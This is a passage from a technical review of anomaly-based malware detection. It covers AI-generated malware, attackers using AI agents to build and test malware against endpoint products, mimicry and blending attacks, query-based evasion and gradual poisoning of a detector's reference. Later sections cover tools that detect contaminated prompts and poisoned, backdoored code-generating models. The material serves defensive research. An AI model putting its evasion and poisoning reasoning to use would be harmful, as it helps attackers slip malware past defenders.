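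None of these is a language model, and the averages cannot be turned back into a working program. The experiment therefore tests how well generated data can imitate malware's features, not whether an attacker could use the result.

The best synthetic samples were close to real ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Bao and colleagues compared the median similarity between synthetic and real samples with the median among real samples alone. The average gap across families was 0.035 for the diffusion model, 0.046 for WGAN-GP and 0.176 for the ordinary GAN. The diffusion model had an advantage because it started from real samples with noise added instead of from pure noise.

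Supervised classifiers could still tell the imitations from real malware. In tests on four families, including the three that the models imitated best, F1 ranged from 0.79 to 1.0, compared with the roughly 0.5 expected if the classifiers could not tell them apart.

The contrast suggests that a detector using only similarity to a reference might accept a synthetic sample that a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds easily recognises. But the reference here was real malware. A sample that resembles malware is not necessarily hard to distinguish from harmless software, and Bao and colleagues did not test whether the synthetic samples were.

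Bao and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to identify the family of real malware could identify the intended family of synthetic samples, with F1 scores as high as 1.00. This result is hard to interpret because they trained a separate embedding model for each family, and separately trained models can assign very different numbers to the same opcode. The classifiers may have been distinguishing between the embedding models rather than the malware families.

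The same problem affects the paper's main practical claim. Adding synthetic samples to the training data raised one classifier's F1 for identifying families from 0.87 to 0.951. If the gain persists with a shared embedding model, synthetic data could help supervised classifiers recognise families with few known samples. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their generators cannot produce attacks with fundamentally new characteristics, which anomaly-based detection is meant to find.

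### What security companies saw

Commercial products encounter working malware from real attackers, but their makers choose which results to publish. McBroom found 12 AI-linked samples on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, and all 12 raised alerts. Most of the other 393 samples in her collection were researchers' demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

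A perfect score on 12 samples is weak evidence. If the samples were independent, a detector that catches only 78% of such malware would still catch all 12 about one time in 20. But the report lists eight versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, and one sample from each of four other families, so the samples were not independent. If each of the five families counts as one independent sample, a detector that catches only 55% would have the same chance of a perfect score.

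Few of the 12 samples clearly contain machine-written code. McBroom says several researchers believe a language model partly generated FunkSec. Another sample is in the collection only because attackers distributed it with AI-themed bait. A third, an installer for a supposed recipe app called Recipe Lister, appears as a "trojanized AI application", but McBroom offers no evidence that AI wrote its code.

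The method of collection also favours the detectors. McBroom's samples came from the company's own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research, so they exclude malware that nobody had noticed. The company sells detection products and can count only what those products record. Its endpoint records cover only December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before the report, so they leave out attackers' use of more recent models.

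Recipe Lister is nevertheless a useful example of anomaly detection. It reached more than 50 organisations, and its valid-looking digital signature at first kept static checks from flagging it. It then stood out as anomalous because few other programs in the organisation had the same signer and the file's entropy was close to the maximum. McBroom calls this behavioural analysis, but both signals are properties of the file rather than of its behaviour when run. The final verdict came from running it in a sandbox.

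Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers the company's investigations from July 2025 to June 2026. Its analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI and confirmed 34 of them as attacks. Another 25 were harmless AI developer tools that had set off behavioural detection, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Sophos added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38. In 35 of these, attackers had exploited AI products or brands, for example with fake installers. Only three involved attackers using AI to help build or run an attack.

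One of the three cases is unusually well documented. Sophos found the source code of a remote access tool, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere, and a change history showing that a person had built it with Claude as a coding agent. The attacker had entered a financial company through a device that Sophos was not monitoring. Behavioural detection flagged the tool as soon as it reached a monitored computer. This is direct evidence that a commercial behavioural detector can catch machine-written malware, but it is a single case.

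In another of the three, Sophos suspects that AI wrote the ransomware but calls the evidence circumstantial. The program encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand.

### An attacker's evasion lab

In the third case, an attacker used AI agents to help develop malware and test it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). These endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools monitor activity on a computer and respond to suspected attacks. Sophos linked the malware lab to an active ransomware group.

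The lab had nearly 80 software modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. According to the lab's documentation, the modules became more successful as the agents refined them, but the test data that Sophos could examine did not support this. Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, said that the company could not fully explain the discrepancy and that hallucination by the language models probably played a role.

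Sophos doubts the claimed improvement, but its doubt does not show that the techniques failed. The published accounts include no success rates. Sophos also has an interest in the answer because its product was one of the targets.

Alerts from an unusual computer in a customer's environment led Sophos to the lab, so at least some of the malware was detected. But a lab that went undetected would not appear in any report. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* concludes that AI sped up development and testing while people directed the work. Faster testing could help attackers even if each attempt is no better, because trying more versions gives them more chances to find one that works.

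### Does behaviour outlast authorship?

McBroom's claim that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs suggests that runtime behaviour is a better reference than text. *LLMalMorph* offers some indirect support. A variant counted as working only if it preserved at least 96% of the original's sequence of Windows calls. Fewer antivirus engines flagged some of the variants that passed this test, even though they made nearly the same calls in the same order as the originals. A detector that used the calls instead of the file might have rated these variants about as suspicious as the originals.

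However, the researchers did not run such a detector. Their test also allowed variants to make extra calls, which could raise or lower an anomaly score. Because they treated variants with very different calls as broken, they may have excluded some that did the same harm in another way.

Malware can change its behaviour without changing its purpose. Rullo gives the example of ransomware that stops encrypting files directly and starts working through another program's process. A language model could help an attacker make that kind of change, as well as reword existing code. The ransomware would still have to encrypt the victim's files, so a detector that looks for mass encryption should stay effective longer than one that relies on a particular sequence of calls.

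McBroom's distinction also fails when malware consults a language model as it runs. Sophos has not confirmed such a case among its customers, but it cites LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team described as using a language model to generate commands during an attack. Those commands could differ between runs. AI agents that carry out intrusions may still be recognisable in other ways. In campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked for Palo Alto Networks (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, 2026), the agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces of how they operated.

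The 25 harmless developer tools in Sophos' cases show that false alarms are a risk, but they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate because Sophos does not report how many such tools ran without setting off an alarm. Coding agents routinely run commands, change files and download software, as attackers do. As more programmers use agents, a detector will flag this activity constantly unless its reference for normal behaviour includes it. Including it makes the detector more likely to miss attacks that look like an agent's work.

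The field evidence also supports monitoring behaviour in general more than it supports anomaly-based detection. McBroom says AI-linked malware shows behavioural signs that existing detection logic already targets. That logic draws on knowledge of earlier attacks, which a one-class detector lacks. Neither McBroom nor Sophos reports how a one-class detector would have performed alone.

A program's behaviour can be as ambiguous as its text. The remote access tool that Claude helped to build was publicly described as a way for its author to manage his own Windows computers. A legitimate tool for that purpose would also wait for instructions and carry them out. To tell a malicious tool from a legitimate one, a detector needs information from outside the program, such as whether the company's administrators installed it.

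## How samples built to look normal get through

Malicious code can look ordinary by accident, but an attacker who knows what a detector measures can also make it look ordinary on purpose. This is easy when the measured features have little to do with the harm the code does, and harder when changing them would stop the code from working.

### Lowering the score without losing the harm

Suppose a detector flags a malicious program z. Let φ(z) be the program's feature values, s the anomaly score and t the threshold. The attacker looks for an altered program z′ that solves a constrained problem:

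minimise s(φ(z′)), subject to z′ running and doing the same harm as z

The attacker succeeds if z′ scores no higher than t. Without the constraint, the problem would be trivial, because any typical harmless program has a low score.

The password stealer B shows how the constraint can help a defender. The detector used three features (string entropy, network calls, and password files opened before connecting) and flagged any program with a d² above 11.34. B opened three password files and had a d² of 50.16. If it opened two, its d² would be 21.41, and the detector would still flag it. Even if the other two features were average, the two password files alone would contribute 20.25. If B opened one file, its d² would be 5.16 and it would get through.

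The attacker can therefore evade this detector only by stealing less, so the detector limits the damage even when it misses the program. This holds only if the password feature covers every way of accessing the passwords. Without that feature, the attacker wouldn't need to steal less, because B's original d² of 1.16 is already below the threshold.

### Mimicking a program's system calls

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested mimicry on pH, a successor to Forrest and colleagues' system-call detector. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can roughly predict its table of normal sequences, since the same software behaves similarly on similar machines. They also assumed that the attacker can take over a program without causing unusual calls. The second assumption does not always hold. In later experiments on four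 Unix programs, the steps leading up to an attack sometimes caused anomalies themselves, particularly when there were many steps.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server, then confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. Next, they used a program to search for a call sequence that would achieve the attacker's aim and that pH would accept without any mismatches.

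The first search failed because the attack relied on three calls that no acceptable sequence could reach. Wagner and Soto then chose a different harmful outcome that did not need those calls, and the second search succeeded. The process took a few hours once they had written the software. A narrow reference can evidently rule out one version of an attack and still allow another that does similar damage.

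Because the new sequence had no mismatches, pH could not have caught it at any threshold. However, Wagner and Soto only checked the sequence against the learned data with a second, stricter detector, and never turned it into a working attack. They also tested only one attack on one program, and said it was unclear how serious a threat mimicry would be in practice.

They advised designers to keep the reference as small and precise as possible, and to record which calls fail and what arguments each call receives. Later detectors learned which arguments are normal. The arguments in the line that copies Ana's documents would include the destination. Checking it would help if the stranger's drive was new to her system, but not if he had taken over the drive she always uses.

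### Blending into network traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the same idea to PAYL, a detector that records how often each byte value occurs in normal network packets. Attackers already had tools that defeated signatures by making every copy of an attack look different. But the copies did not look like normal traffic, so an anomaly-based detector could still catch them.

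Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department, more than 4.3 million packets, and gave the simulated attacker one more day of traffic to study. They tested two versions of PAYL, one that counts single bytes and one that counts pairs, at three packet lengths. In all six combinations, PAYL could catch every attack from the best existing tool while flagging no more than one in 10,000 normal packets.

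The blended attacks, whose byte frequencies matched normal traffic, were far harder to detect. They got through in all six combinations, even when PAYL's threshold was low enough to flag 10% of normal packets. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets to learn a good enough profile of normal traffic. The low threshold did force the attacker to spread the attack over more packets, at least 12 when the packets were shortest, compared with five at the highest threshold.

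Counting pairs of bytes helped only a little. Pairs describe traffic in more detail, but pair counts also vary more across normal traffic, so PAYL needed a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms. Neither version measures what an attack does to the computer that receives it, so the attacker is free to change the bytes. Attackers had less freedom to change system calls, because a program does most of its damage through them.

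### Learning from the detector's answers

An attacker who does not know the detector's reference can learn from its verdicts. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) worked out how many verdicts he needs. Their attacker has one sample that the detector accepts, but it flags the one he wants to use. He can submit any combination of feature values and learn whether the detector accepts it. Each change to a feature carries a penalty, and he wants an accepted sample whose total penalty is close to the lowest possible.

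The number of queries an attacker needs depends on the shape of the region the detector accepts. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The region within a fixed Mahalanobis distance of the mean is convex, as is a ball around normal data in the original features. For such detectors, Nelson and colleagues give a method that needs on the order of D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker needs to find only one good point, so they can avoid mapping the whole boundary, which can take exponentially many queries.

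D⁵ is 100,000 for 10 features and 10 billion for 100. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures show only how the number of queries grows. Still, a detector's owner might well notice that much testing. If the flagged region is convex instead, as it is when a flat plane separates the two regions, the attacker needs far fewer queries, and the number grows roughly in proportion to D. Support vector machines that use a similarity measure can have accepted regions of almost any shape, and Nelson and colleagues left the problem of evading them open.

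They also list obstacles that a real attacker would face. The attacker may not know all the features the detector uses, may get unreliable answers from it, and has to submit real objects such as emails instead of lists of numbers. The queries may also reveal the attack, because they centre on the sample the attacker wants to use.

A generative model produces programs directly, so an attacker can submit each one to the detector and keep any that pass. If each variant has a 1% chance of passing and the variants are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance that at least one gets through. If only a fifth of those that pass still work, as with the less-detected Conti variants in *LLMalMorph*, the attacker needs about 1,500 variants for the same chance of getting a working one through.

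If an attacker only generates variants at random and keeps those that pass, the 300th is no more likely to pass than the first. Using each result to guide the next attempt can improve the odds. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) describes several generators that keep altering a malicious file until the target classifier stops flagging it. Some use reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm to favour changes that worked before. A defender can slow this process by limiting queries and returning verdicts without scores, but these measures do little against an attacker who has his own copy of the detector.

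### From feature values to a working program

Researchers often test evasion by changing only feature values, the numbers that represent a program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this a feature-space attack, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself. They explain that a successful feature-space attack may not carry over to real programs, because the function that turns a program into feature values usually can't be reversed, and there may be no working program with the values the attacker wants.

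Even when a suitable program exists, making one change can force others. Adding a call to an outside function, for example, also requires valid arguments and the right library, both of which may alter other features. If δ is the change the attacker wants, the altered program has the features

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. He usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the anomaly score.

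Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints on a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to change the program, and the program must keep its function. The changed program should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any automatic clean-up the defender applies first, such as removing code that never runs.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that an attack on real programs can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that real programs impose. A detector that withstands every feature-space attack within those limits is therefore safe from evasion. But a successful feature-space attack does not guarantee a successful attack with a real program, so a detector vulnerable to the first might still be hard to evade in practice.

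Pierazzi and colleagues tested an automated attack on a dataset of 170,000 Android apps. The attack evaded both a leading malware classifier and a version hardened against evasion, and took a few minutes on average to produce each altered app. The attacker knew everything about the classifier, which was supervised and used static features.

For network traffic, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes turning features back into packets as a significant barrier that usually rules out using feature-space methods directly. It also points out that researchers who altered real packets had not checked whether the results were still harmful. Without that check, an evasion rate may include attacks that no longer work.

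### The best that any detector can do

How closely malicious code resembles harmless code sets a limit on every detector, including one trained on examples of both. Let P be the distribution of feature values among harmless programs and Q the distribution among malicious ones. A detector flags programs whose features fall in some region A, so its detection rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any region can produce:

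TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It follows directly that

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.1 and the false positive rate is 1%, the detection rate is at most 11%. At npm's base rate of about one malicious package in 1,000, only about 1% of the alarms would be for malicious packages.

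The same bound limits the AUROC. Write δ for the distance. At a false positive rate of f, the detection rate is at most f + δ, and it can never exceed 1. The area under that line is

AUROC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2

which is 0.595 when δ is 0.1.

A real detector may fall well short of the ceiling. Suppose the only difference between the two kinds of code is a property found in 11% of malicious programs and 1% of harmless ones. Flagging every program with this property catches 11% of the malicious ones, which is the ceiling at a false positive rate of 1%. If instead 30% of malicious programs and 20% of harmless ones have the property, the distance between the two kinds is still 0.1. But to keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector can flag only one in 20 of the programs with the property, so it catches 1.5% of the malicious ones.

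A one-class detector has the further disadvantage of being built without information about Q. In the invented perplexity example, where machine-written malicious programs scored lower than harmless human-written ones, the total variation distance is about 0.58. The table compares what different rules could achieve at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Rule | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Ceiling from the total variation distance | 68% |
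| Best rule for someone who knows both distributions | 48% |
| Flags code that is too surprising or too predictable | 26% |
| Flags only surprising code | Below 0.01% |

The last two rules use only the harmless distribution, and both fall well short even though the two distributions are fairly easy to tell apart.

The ceiling also depends on which features the detector has. For the line that copies Ana's documents, the distance is zero if the detector has only the text, but it could be close to 1 if the detector also has reliable information about who controls the drive. Mimicry reduces the distance by moving Q towards P. A feature that the attacker cannot change without giving up the harm limits how close he can move Q to P.

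### Judging many samples together

A small difference between two distributions is easier to detect with more samples. A defender could therefore judge 50 programs from the same source together and flag the source if enough of them have the suspicious property. The table applies this to the two cases with a distance of 0.1, assuming that the programs are independent and that a malicious source produces only malicious programs.

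| Share with the property, harmless and malicious | One program: detection at 1% false positives | Rule for 50 programs | False positive rate for sources | Detection rate for sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 11% | 11% | At least 4 have it | 0.2% | 81% |
| 20% and 30% | 1.5% | At least 18 have it | 0.6% | 22% |

The bound still applies with pooling, but to each group of 50 as a whole. The distance between a harmless group and a malicious group is much larger than the distance between a single harmless program and a single malicious one.

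Pooling depends on demanding assumptions. If only one in ten of a source's programs is malicious, the rule in the first row catches about 2% of such sources instead of 81%. Fifty near-copies of one program provide little more information than one copy, because they all have the property or all lack it. An attacker who publishes a single package under a new name leaves the defender with no other samples to pool. Pooling works better for a developer monitoring its own code-writing model, since every output comes from a known source. The influence-function test for contaminated prompts, for example, works on whole batches.

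### Keeping the features secret

Blending works because the attacker knows what the detector measures. Fogla and colleagues suggest a randomised version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes separated by a gap. The defender picks the gap size at random before training and keeps it secret. An attacker who knows everything else about the detector would have to guess the gap or match normal traffic for every gap at once. Using several models with different gaps would make blending harder still. Fogla and colleagues call their early results promising but leave a full analysis for later work.

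Using several models can raise the false positive rate. If the detector flags anything that at least one of five models flags, and each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate could be as high as 5%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the operator would have to set each model's rate at 0.2%, which also lowers the number of attacks each one catches. Fogla and colleagues also warn that a detector with too many features may fit its training data too closely and make more errors.

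Keeping the choice of features secret protects a detector less as the attacker learns from its verdicts, so a fair test should give the attacker everything except that choice and count the queries needed to evade detection. Choosing new features would make the attacker start again. But secrecy offers little protection against code that resembles harmless code in every feature the defender might choose, and a language model may produce such code even when nobody is trying to evade a detector.

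### Measuring what the code does

Features tied to the harm are a sturdier defence, as the password example suggests. A defender can test for this by altering malicious programs in ways that preserve the harm and checking whether the feature changes. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack which revealed that PDF malware detectors relied heavily on whether a file contained fonts, which has no necessary connection with being malicious. They note that such brittle features are usually the first to change when developers improve a model.

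A feature can pass this test and still be of little use if harmless programs share it. Any tool that encrypts a user's files, including legitimate backup software, must write encrypted data. In terms of the bound, the attacker can't change Q on this feature, but Q is still close to P. The best features are therefore necessary for the harm and rare in harmless code, and some kinds of harm may have no such feature.

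Such features also take more work to measure. Fogla and colleagues point out that modelling the meaning of traffic generally takes more computation than counting bytes, which matters for a detector that has to keep up with a fast network. A package registry can spend more time on each sample, but it may still have to run the code to find out what it does, and code does not always show its full behaviour in a sandbox.

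### Training against altered samples

Adversarial training adds altered malicious samples, correctly labelled, to the training data so that a detector learns to recognise them. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested this and other defences on Android malware in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. They designed a new attack for features that are either present or absent, and counted how many features it had to change.

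Four of the defences added a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. One of these, KDE, uses density estimation and is probably the closest to a one-class detector. The attack succeeded against all four more than 90% of the time with fewer than 10 changes, and every time with 20.

Adversarially trained models did better when the attacker could make only a few changes. Without a limit, the attack beat two of them 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. The strongest defence, PAD-SMA, combines adversarial training with a second detector:

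| Changes allowed | Attack success against PAD-SMA |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 36.34% |
| Up to 50 | 89.79% |
| Unlimited | 94.56% |

In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 attacks had succeeded against PAD-SMA more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on changes. A defence can therefore look strong only because nobody has tried a good enough attack. PAD-SMA also needs much more computation and is less accurate on harmless apps, so it raises more false alarms.

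These results are a worst case. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. They changed only feature values, so the success rates do not show how often an attacker could build a working app with those values. The malware detectors were also supervised.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to a one-class detector because its training data has no malicious samples to alter. Developers could alter harmless samples instead, but this mainly teaches the detector to tolerate small changes to harmless code. That may reduce false alarms, but it could also widen the range of code the detector accepts and make mimicry easier. Developers could also train on synthetic anomalies, but if these differ greatly from harmless code, they won't help the detector catch malicious code that closely resembles it.

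### Changing what counts as normal

An attacker can try to change the reference instead of changing his code to fit it. This is possible when a detector keeps learning from samples it has accepted, as Amalfi did. He could submit samples just normal enough for the detector to accept, wait for it to learn from them, and then submit slightly stranger ones.

A detector might accept any sample within a distance R of a centre, where the centre is a running average of about n recently accepted samples. Each newly accepted sample moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them. If an attacker supplied all the new data, each sample could move the centre by up to R/n, and enough samples could move it anywhere.

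Harmless samples pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new samples and has moved the centre a distance D from the average of the harmless data. His samples push it further by νR/n per new sample on average, and the harmless ones pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = νR / (1 − ν)

The furthest sample the detector will accept is R + D = R/(1 − ν) from the harmless average, where R is the detector's acceptance radius, D is how far the attacker has shifted its center, and ν is the attacker's share of the new data. If R is 3 and the attack is at a distance of 5, the attacker must supply at least 40% of the new data. Supplying 5% extends the maximum distance only from 3 to about 3.16. This assumes the detector keeps accepting all the harmless samples. If it starts to reject some on the far side, the harmless samples pull the center back less, but the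 rise in false alarms also warns the operator.

This protection comes from averaging, and more flexible detectors may lack it. Suppose a detector accepts anything within a distance of 1 from any stored example, much like the rule that works when harmless and malicious code are a known distance apart. If an attack is 4 away from the nearest example, the attacker needs to submit only three samples first, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 along the way. Each is accepted and stored, which brings the next one within range. Adding harmless data elsewhere doesn't prevent this.

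An attacker can use harmless files to shift what an anomaly-based detector treats as normal. Kozák and Jureček altered harmless Windows programs so that a classifier mistook them for malware. Adding these programs to a supervised classifier's training data lowered its performance more than adding altered malware did. They did not test a one-class detector, but such a detector learns only from harmless files. If its training data includes harmless programs with features typical of malware, real malware will look more normal. Screening new training data for malicious code would not remove these programs, because they contain none.

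A fixed reference avoids gradual poisoning, but it becomes outdated and still has to be clean from the start. An operator who needs to update the reference can limit how much new data comes from any one source, although an attacker may get around this by opening many accounts. The operator can also keep a fixed set of known attacks and score them before and after each update. If their anomaly scores fall, the new data have made those attacks look more normal, whether or not anyone intended it.

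## Checking what a code-writing model produces

A company that runs its own code-writing model has more information to work with than a package registry does. It can record every prompt and action, give the model the same request many times, and compare the model's new code with its old code.

Repeated sampling helps to find rare behaviour. If a model adds a hidden entry point to 2% of its answers to a certain request, a set of 100 answers has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Repeated sampling will not reveal the entry point if it comes from a model backdoor and the request lacks the trigger.

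The record of prompts helps in judging whether code fits the request. Opening a network connection is ordinary in a web application but odd when the user asked for a temperature converter. If Ana asked the model to back up her documents to `/mnt/backup`, the line that copies them there does what she asked, but the prompts don't reveal whether a stranger controls the drive.

### Choosing what to compare with

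Knowing the author does not settle which examples count as normal. A developer has at least three choices:

| Reference | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to harmless prompts | Requests that make the model behave unusually | Harmful code that the model also writes for harmless prompts |
| The model's earlier answers | Changes over time or after retraining | Harm that the model did from the start |
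| The previous version of the software project | New behaviour that a code change introduces | Harm already in the project, or harm that resembles what the project already does |

Each choice assumes that something is harmless. A developer who uses harmless prompts assumes that the model will answer them with harmless code, which may be false if an attacker has poisoned the model's training data.

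Using a model's earlier answers as the baseline raises a different problem, because users' requests change too. Suppose 3% of the functions that a model wrote last month opened a network connection, and 6% of this month's do. With 10,000 functions a month, the rise is too large to be chance, but it could come from a new customer who builds web tools. The developer can rule out this explanation by giving the old and new versions the same prompts. That comparison covers only the prompts tested, and it can't reveal harm that both versions do.

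The closest measured result for this kind of profile concerns human programmers. Ganz and colleagues trained a detector to find unusual contributor behaviour in a project's history, without analysing the code itself. It detected 15 of 19 attacks, with an average false positive rate of 10.75%, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026). A model may behave more consistently than a person, which would make its profile narrower, but a new version can change that behaviour abruptly.

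The previous version of a project, which Amalfi used for npm packages, is often the easiest reference to obtain.

### Comparing a batch of prompts with harmless ones

*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* presents CodeSIFT, a test for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code, such as a web page that doesn't check whether a user has permission to see it. CodeSIFT uses harmless prompts as the reference. It relies on an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one example had more weight in its training. The test is based on the premise that a model would have to change more to learn insecure code than ordinary code.

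CodeSIFT first samples 25 completions for every prompt in the batch under test and in the harmless reference. For each completion, it calculates the gradient g, which shows how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that completion. It then adjusts the gradient for the curvature H, a matrix that describes how quickly the model's predictions of ordinary code get worse as the parameters change. The influence score of a prompt is

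score = ε × average of ‖H⁻¹g‖ over its completions

where ε is a small fixed weight, set to 0.001.

Adjusting for curvature can affect a completion's score more than the size of its gradient does. In an invented model with two parameters, the curvatures are 4 and 0.5, so ordinary code constrains the first parameter much more tightly. One completion has the gradient (2.8, 0.2) and another has (2, 2), both with a length of about 2.8. Dividing each component by its parameter's curvature gives (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 4), with lengths of 0.8 and 4.0. The second completion scores five times as high because fitting it depends heavily on the second parameter, which ordinary code constrains only loosely.

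The full matrix H is too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers approximated it for part of the network. They used 100 samples from a public code collection because developers rarely disclose their training data. The approximation is crude, but it applies equally to harmless and malicious prompts. They argue that its errors therefore cancel out unless they differ between the two sets.

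The last step is Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two groups have different averages. It doesn't require the two groups to vary by the same amount, which is useful because a batch that mixes harmless and malicious prompts may vary more than a harmless one. The test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is a group's average score, s its standard deviation and n its number of prompts. Group 1 is the batch under test and group 2 is the reference. CodeSIFT flags the batch if t is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

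Suppose harmless prompts score 10 on average and malicious prompts score 12, both with a standard deviation of 2. A typical malicious prompt is hard to pick out because 16% of harmless prompts score higher, so the test needs a batch. The table shows typical results for batches, each compared with a reference of the same size. The last column gives the probability that a harmless batch would produce a t at least as large.

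| Prompts in the batch | Malicious share | t | Probability for a harmless batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 3.3 | 0.05% |
| 400 | 20% | 2.7 | 0.3% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the test would flag the last two batches and miss the first. If only 1% of the prompts were malicious, the batch and the reference would each need more than 100,000 prompts for even a 50% chance of detection. A developer would therefore do better to test each user's prompts separately than to pool them.

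### How well CodeSIFT worked

The researchers wrote 800 Python records by hand, half of them harmless and half designed to elicit a security flaw. Each record combines an instruction with code that has a gap to fill. The records form two datasets, one covering authentication and login sessions and the other covering infrastructure and cloud services. The researchers ran several code models on the malicious records to confirm that the intended flaws appeared.

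The experiments used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: IBM's Granite, DeepSeek-Coder and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The AUROC in these tests is the probability that a contaminated batch looks more suspicious than a clean one, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC for single files. On the authentication dataset, the AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 across the models at the lowest share of malicious prompts, and reached nearly 1.0 when 40% to 50% of the prompts were malicious. Detection was harder on the infrastructure dataset, where the AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98.

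The abstract gives 0.98 as the best AUROC. This is the highest score on the harder dataset, so it slightly understates the best overall result, but it was measured on batches with far more contamination than a developer would normally expect.

On the authentication dataset, CodeSIFT came close to its maximum AUROC with 20 to 30 prompts, and five completions per prompt worked about as well as 25.

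For comparison, the researchers used Bandit and Semgrep, which search code for known insecure patterns, and a tool of their own that follows untrusted data through a program. They applied the same t-test to the share of completions that each tool flagged. Bandit came close to CodeSIFT on DeepSeek-Coder, with an AUROC of about 0.76 to 1.0, but was near chance on the other two models. Semgrep and the researchers' own tool often had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to flag completions of harmless prompts more often. In some settings, their AUROC fell almost to zero as the batches grew. Someone who knew the direction of the error in advance could reverse the tools' verdicts, but it varied from model to model.

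CodeSIFT's false positive rate closely matched the rate the researchers set, for settings from 1% to 9%. A developer could therefore choose the rate without having any malicious prompts. At 1%, a developer who tests 1,000 clean batches a day would still get about ten false alarms a day. All the harmless prompts in the experiment came from the same hand-written collection, so a harmless batch on a new subject or in another programming language might score differently from the reference and raise an alarm.

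The influence score may not detect insecurity itself. CodeSIFT assumes that prompts leading to insecure code are a small and unusual part of a model's training data. But it also cites Pearce and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in roughly 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot suggested in security-related scenarios. Insecure code may therefore be ordinary for some tasks.

Other differences between the two sets of prompts could have helped the detector. The researchers matched the two broad domains so that the subject would not reveal which prompts were malicious. The match is loose, however, because the harmless set includes everyday data-handling utilities and the malicious set includes specialised topics such as attacks on web caches. Length could also be a clue, because the loss in CodeSIFT's formula is a sum over tokens and longer completions may therefore tend to score higher. The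 researchers do not report comparing lengths.

Even if CodeSIFT detects insecure code, it flags whole batches and does not identify the prompts responsible. It also targets security flaws rather than malware. A model that has learned to insert backdoors into routine code would probably need to change little to learn more of them, so code containing them could get a low score.

### When repetition is the warning sign

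If a model is poisoned, its answers to harmless prompts may contain the planted code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a tool that looks for poisoned models by checking whether they repeat the same insecure structure across different prompts, since a clean model's completions normally vary.

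The defender first names a type of security flaw and supplies 20 prompts, each a harmless piece of code that stops just before the flaw could occur. For each token in a vocabulary, CodeScan adds that token to the end of all 20 prompts and has the model continue them. This works because a poisoned model that has produced the first token of the planted code will probably produce the rest, even without the trigger. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the model's parameters or training data.

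CodeScan compares the 20 completions line by line. It converts each line into a syntax tree and replaces names and constants with placeholders, so lines with the same structure match even if their variable names differ. A structure is dominant if more than five completions share it and it is at least twice as common as the next most common one. For example, if 14 completions share one structure, four share another and two share a third, the first structure is dominant.

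When no structure is dominant, CodeScan measures the entropy of the group sizes. If the entropy is above 85% of its maximum, CodeScan stops following the completions at that line. Below that limit, it continues with the two largest groups. For example, groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 have an entropy of 1.99 bits, and the maximum for four groups is 2 bits, so CodeScan stops.

Harmless code also repeats. Yan and colleagues found that adding the token `month` led a model to write out the names of the months for many different prompts. CodeScan therefore passes each repeated structure to the language model GPT-5 mini, which checks it for the flaw that the defender named. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for language models in general, looks for repeated text without such a check, and it flagged an average of 70% of clean models.

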